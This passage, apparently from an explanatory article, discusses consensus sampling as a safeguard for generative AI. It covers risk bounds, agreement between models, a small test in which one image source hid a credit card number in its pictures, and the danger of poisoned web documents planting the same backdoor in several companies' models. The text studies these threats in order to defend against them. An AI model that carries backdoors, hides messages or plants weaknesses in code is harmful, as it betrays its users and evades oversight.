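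The guarantee is useful only if safe models almost never show the behavior in question. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time on the safest models, multiplying by ten gives a limit of 50%, which is too high to be useful. A safe model should be far less likely to plant a particular weakness in code or hide a message in a picture.

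The method also needs the safe models to give similar answers. Kalai and colleagues measure this by the models' overlap, which is 1 if they agree on the probability of every answer and 0 if they never give the same answer. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of getting no answer is at most 0.9^R. That is about 35% when R is 10 and 4% when R is 30, but raising R from 10 to 30 also triples the limit on risk. For long texts, the overlap between two language models may be close to zero because there are so many ways to write the same thing, and the program would then hardly ever answer. It should work better for yes-or-no decisions and other short answers.

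In a small experiment, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. A source chosen at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts, and with R set to 4 it always gave an answer. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed far more than two companies' models would. Thirty attempts also can't rule out a failure rate of several percent. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes tracking how often answers are rejected and excluding models that seem unsafe for a particular task.

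Hybrid key exchange needs only one of its two algorithms to be secure. With s set to 1, consensus sampling can also keep its safety guarantee with a single safe model, but then one bad model can stop it from ever answering. To be both safe and useful, it needs a majority of safe models that overlap. With three models and s set to 2, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in at least two of them to get it through.

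Cryptographers can pair two algorithms that depend on unrelated mathematical problems, so that breaking one doesn't break the other. Pairing AI models from different companies may offer less protection, because the companies train on much of the same public text. An attacker who leaves a few hundred poisoned documents online could affect several companies' models at once, and those models would then give the same unsafe answer.
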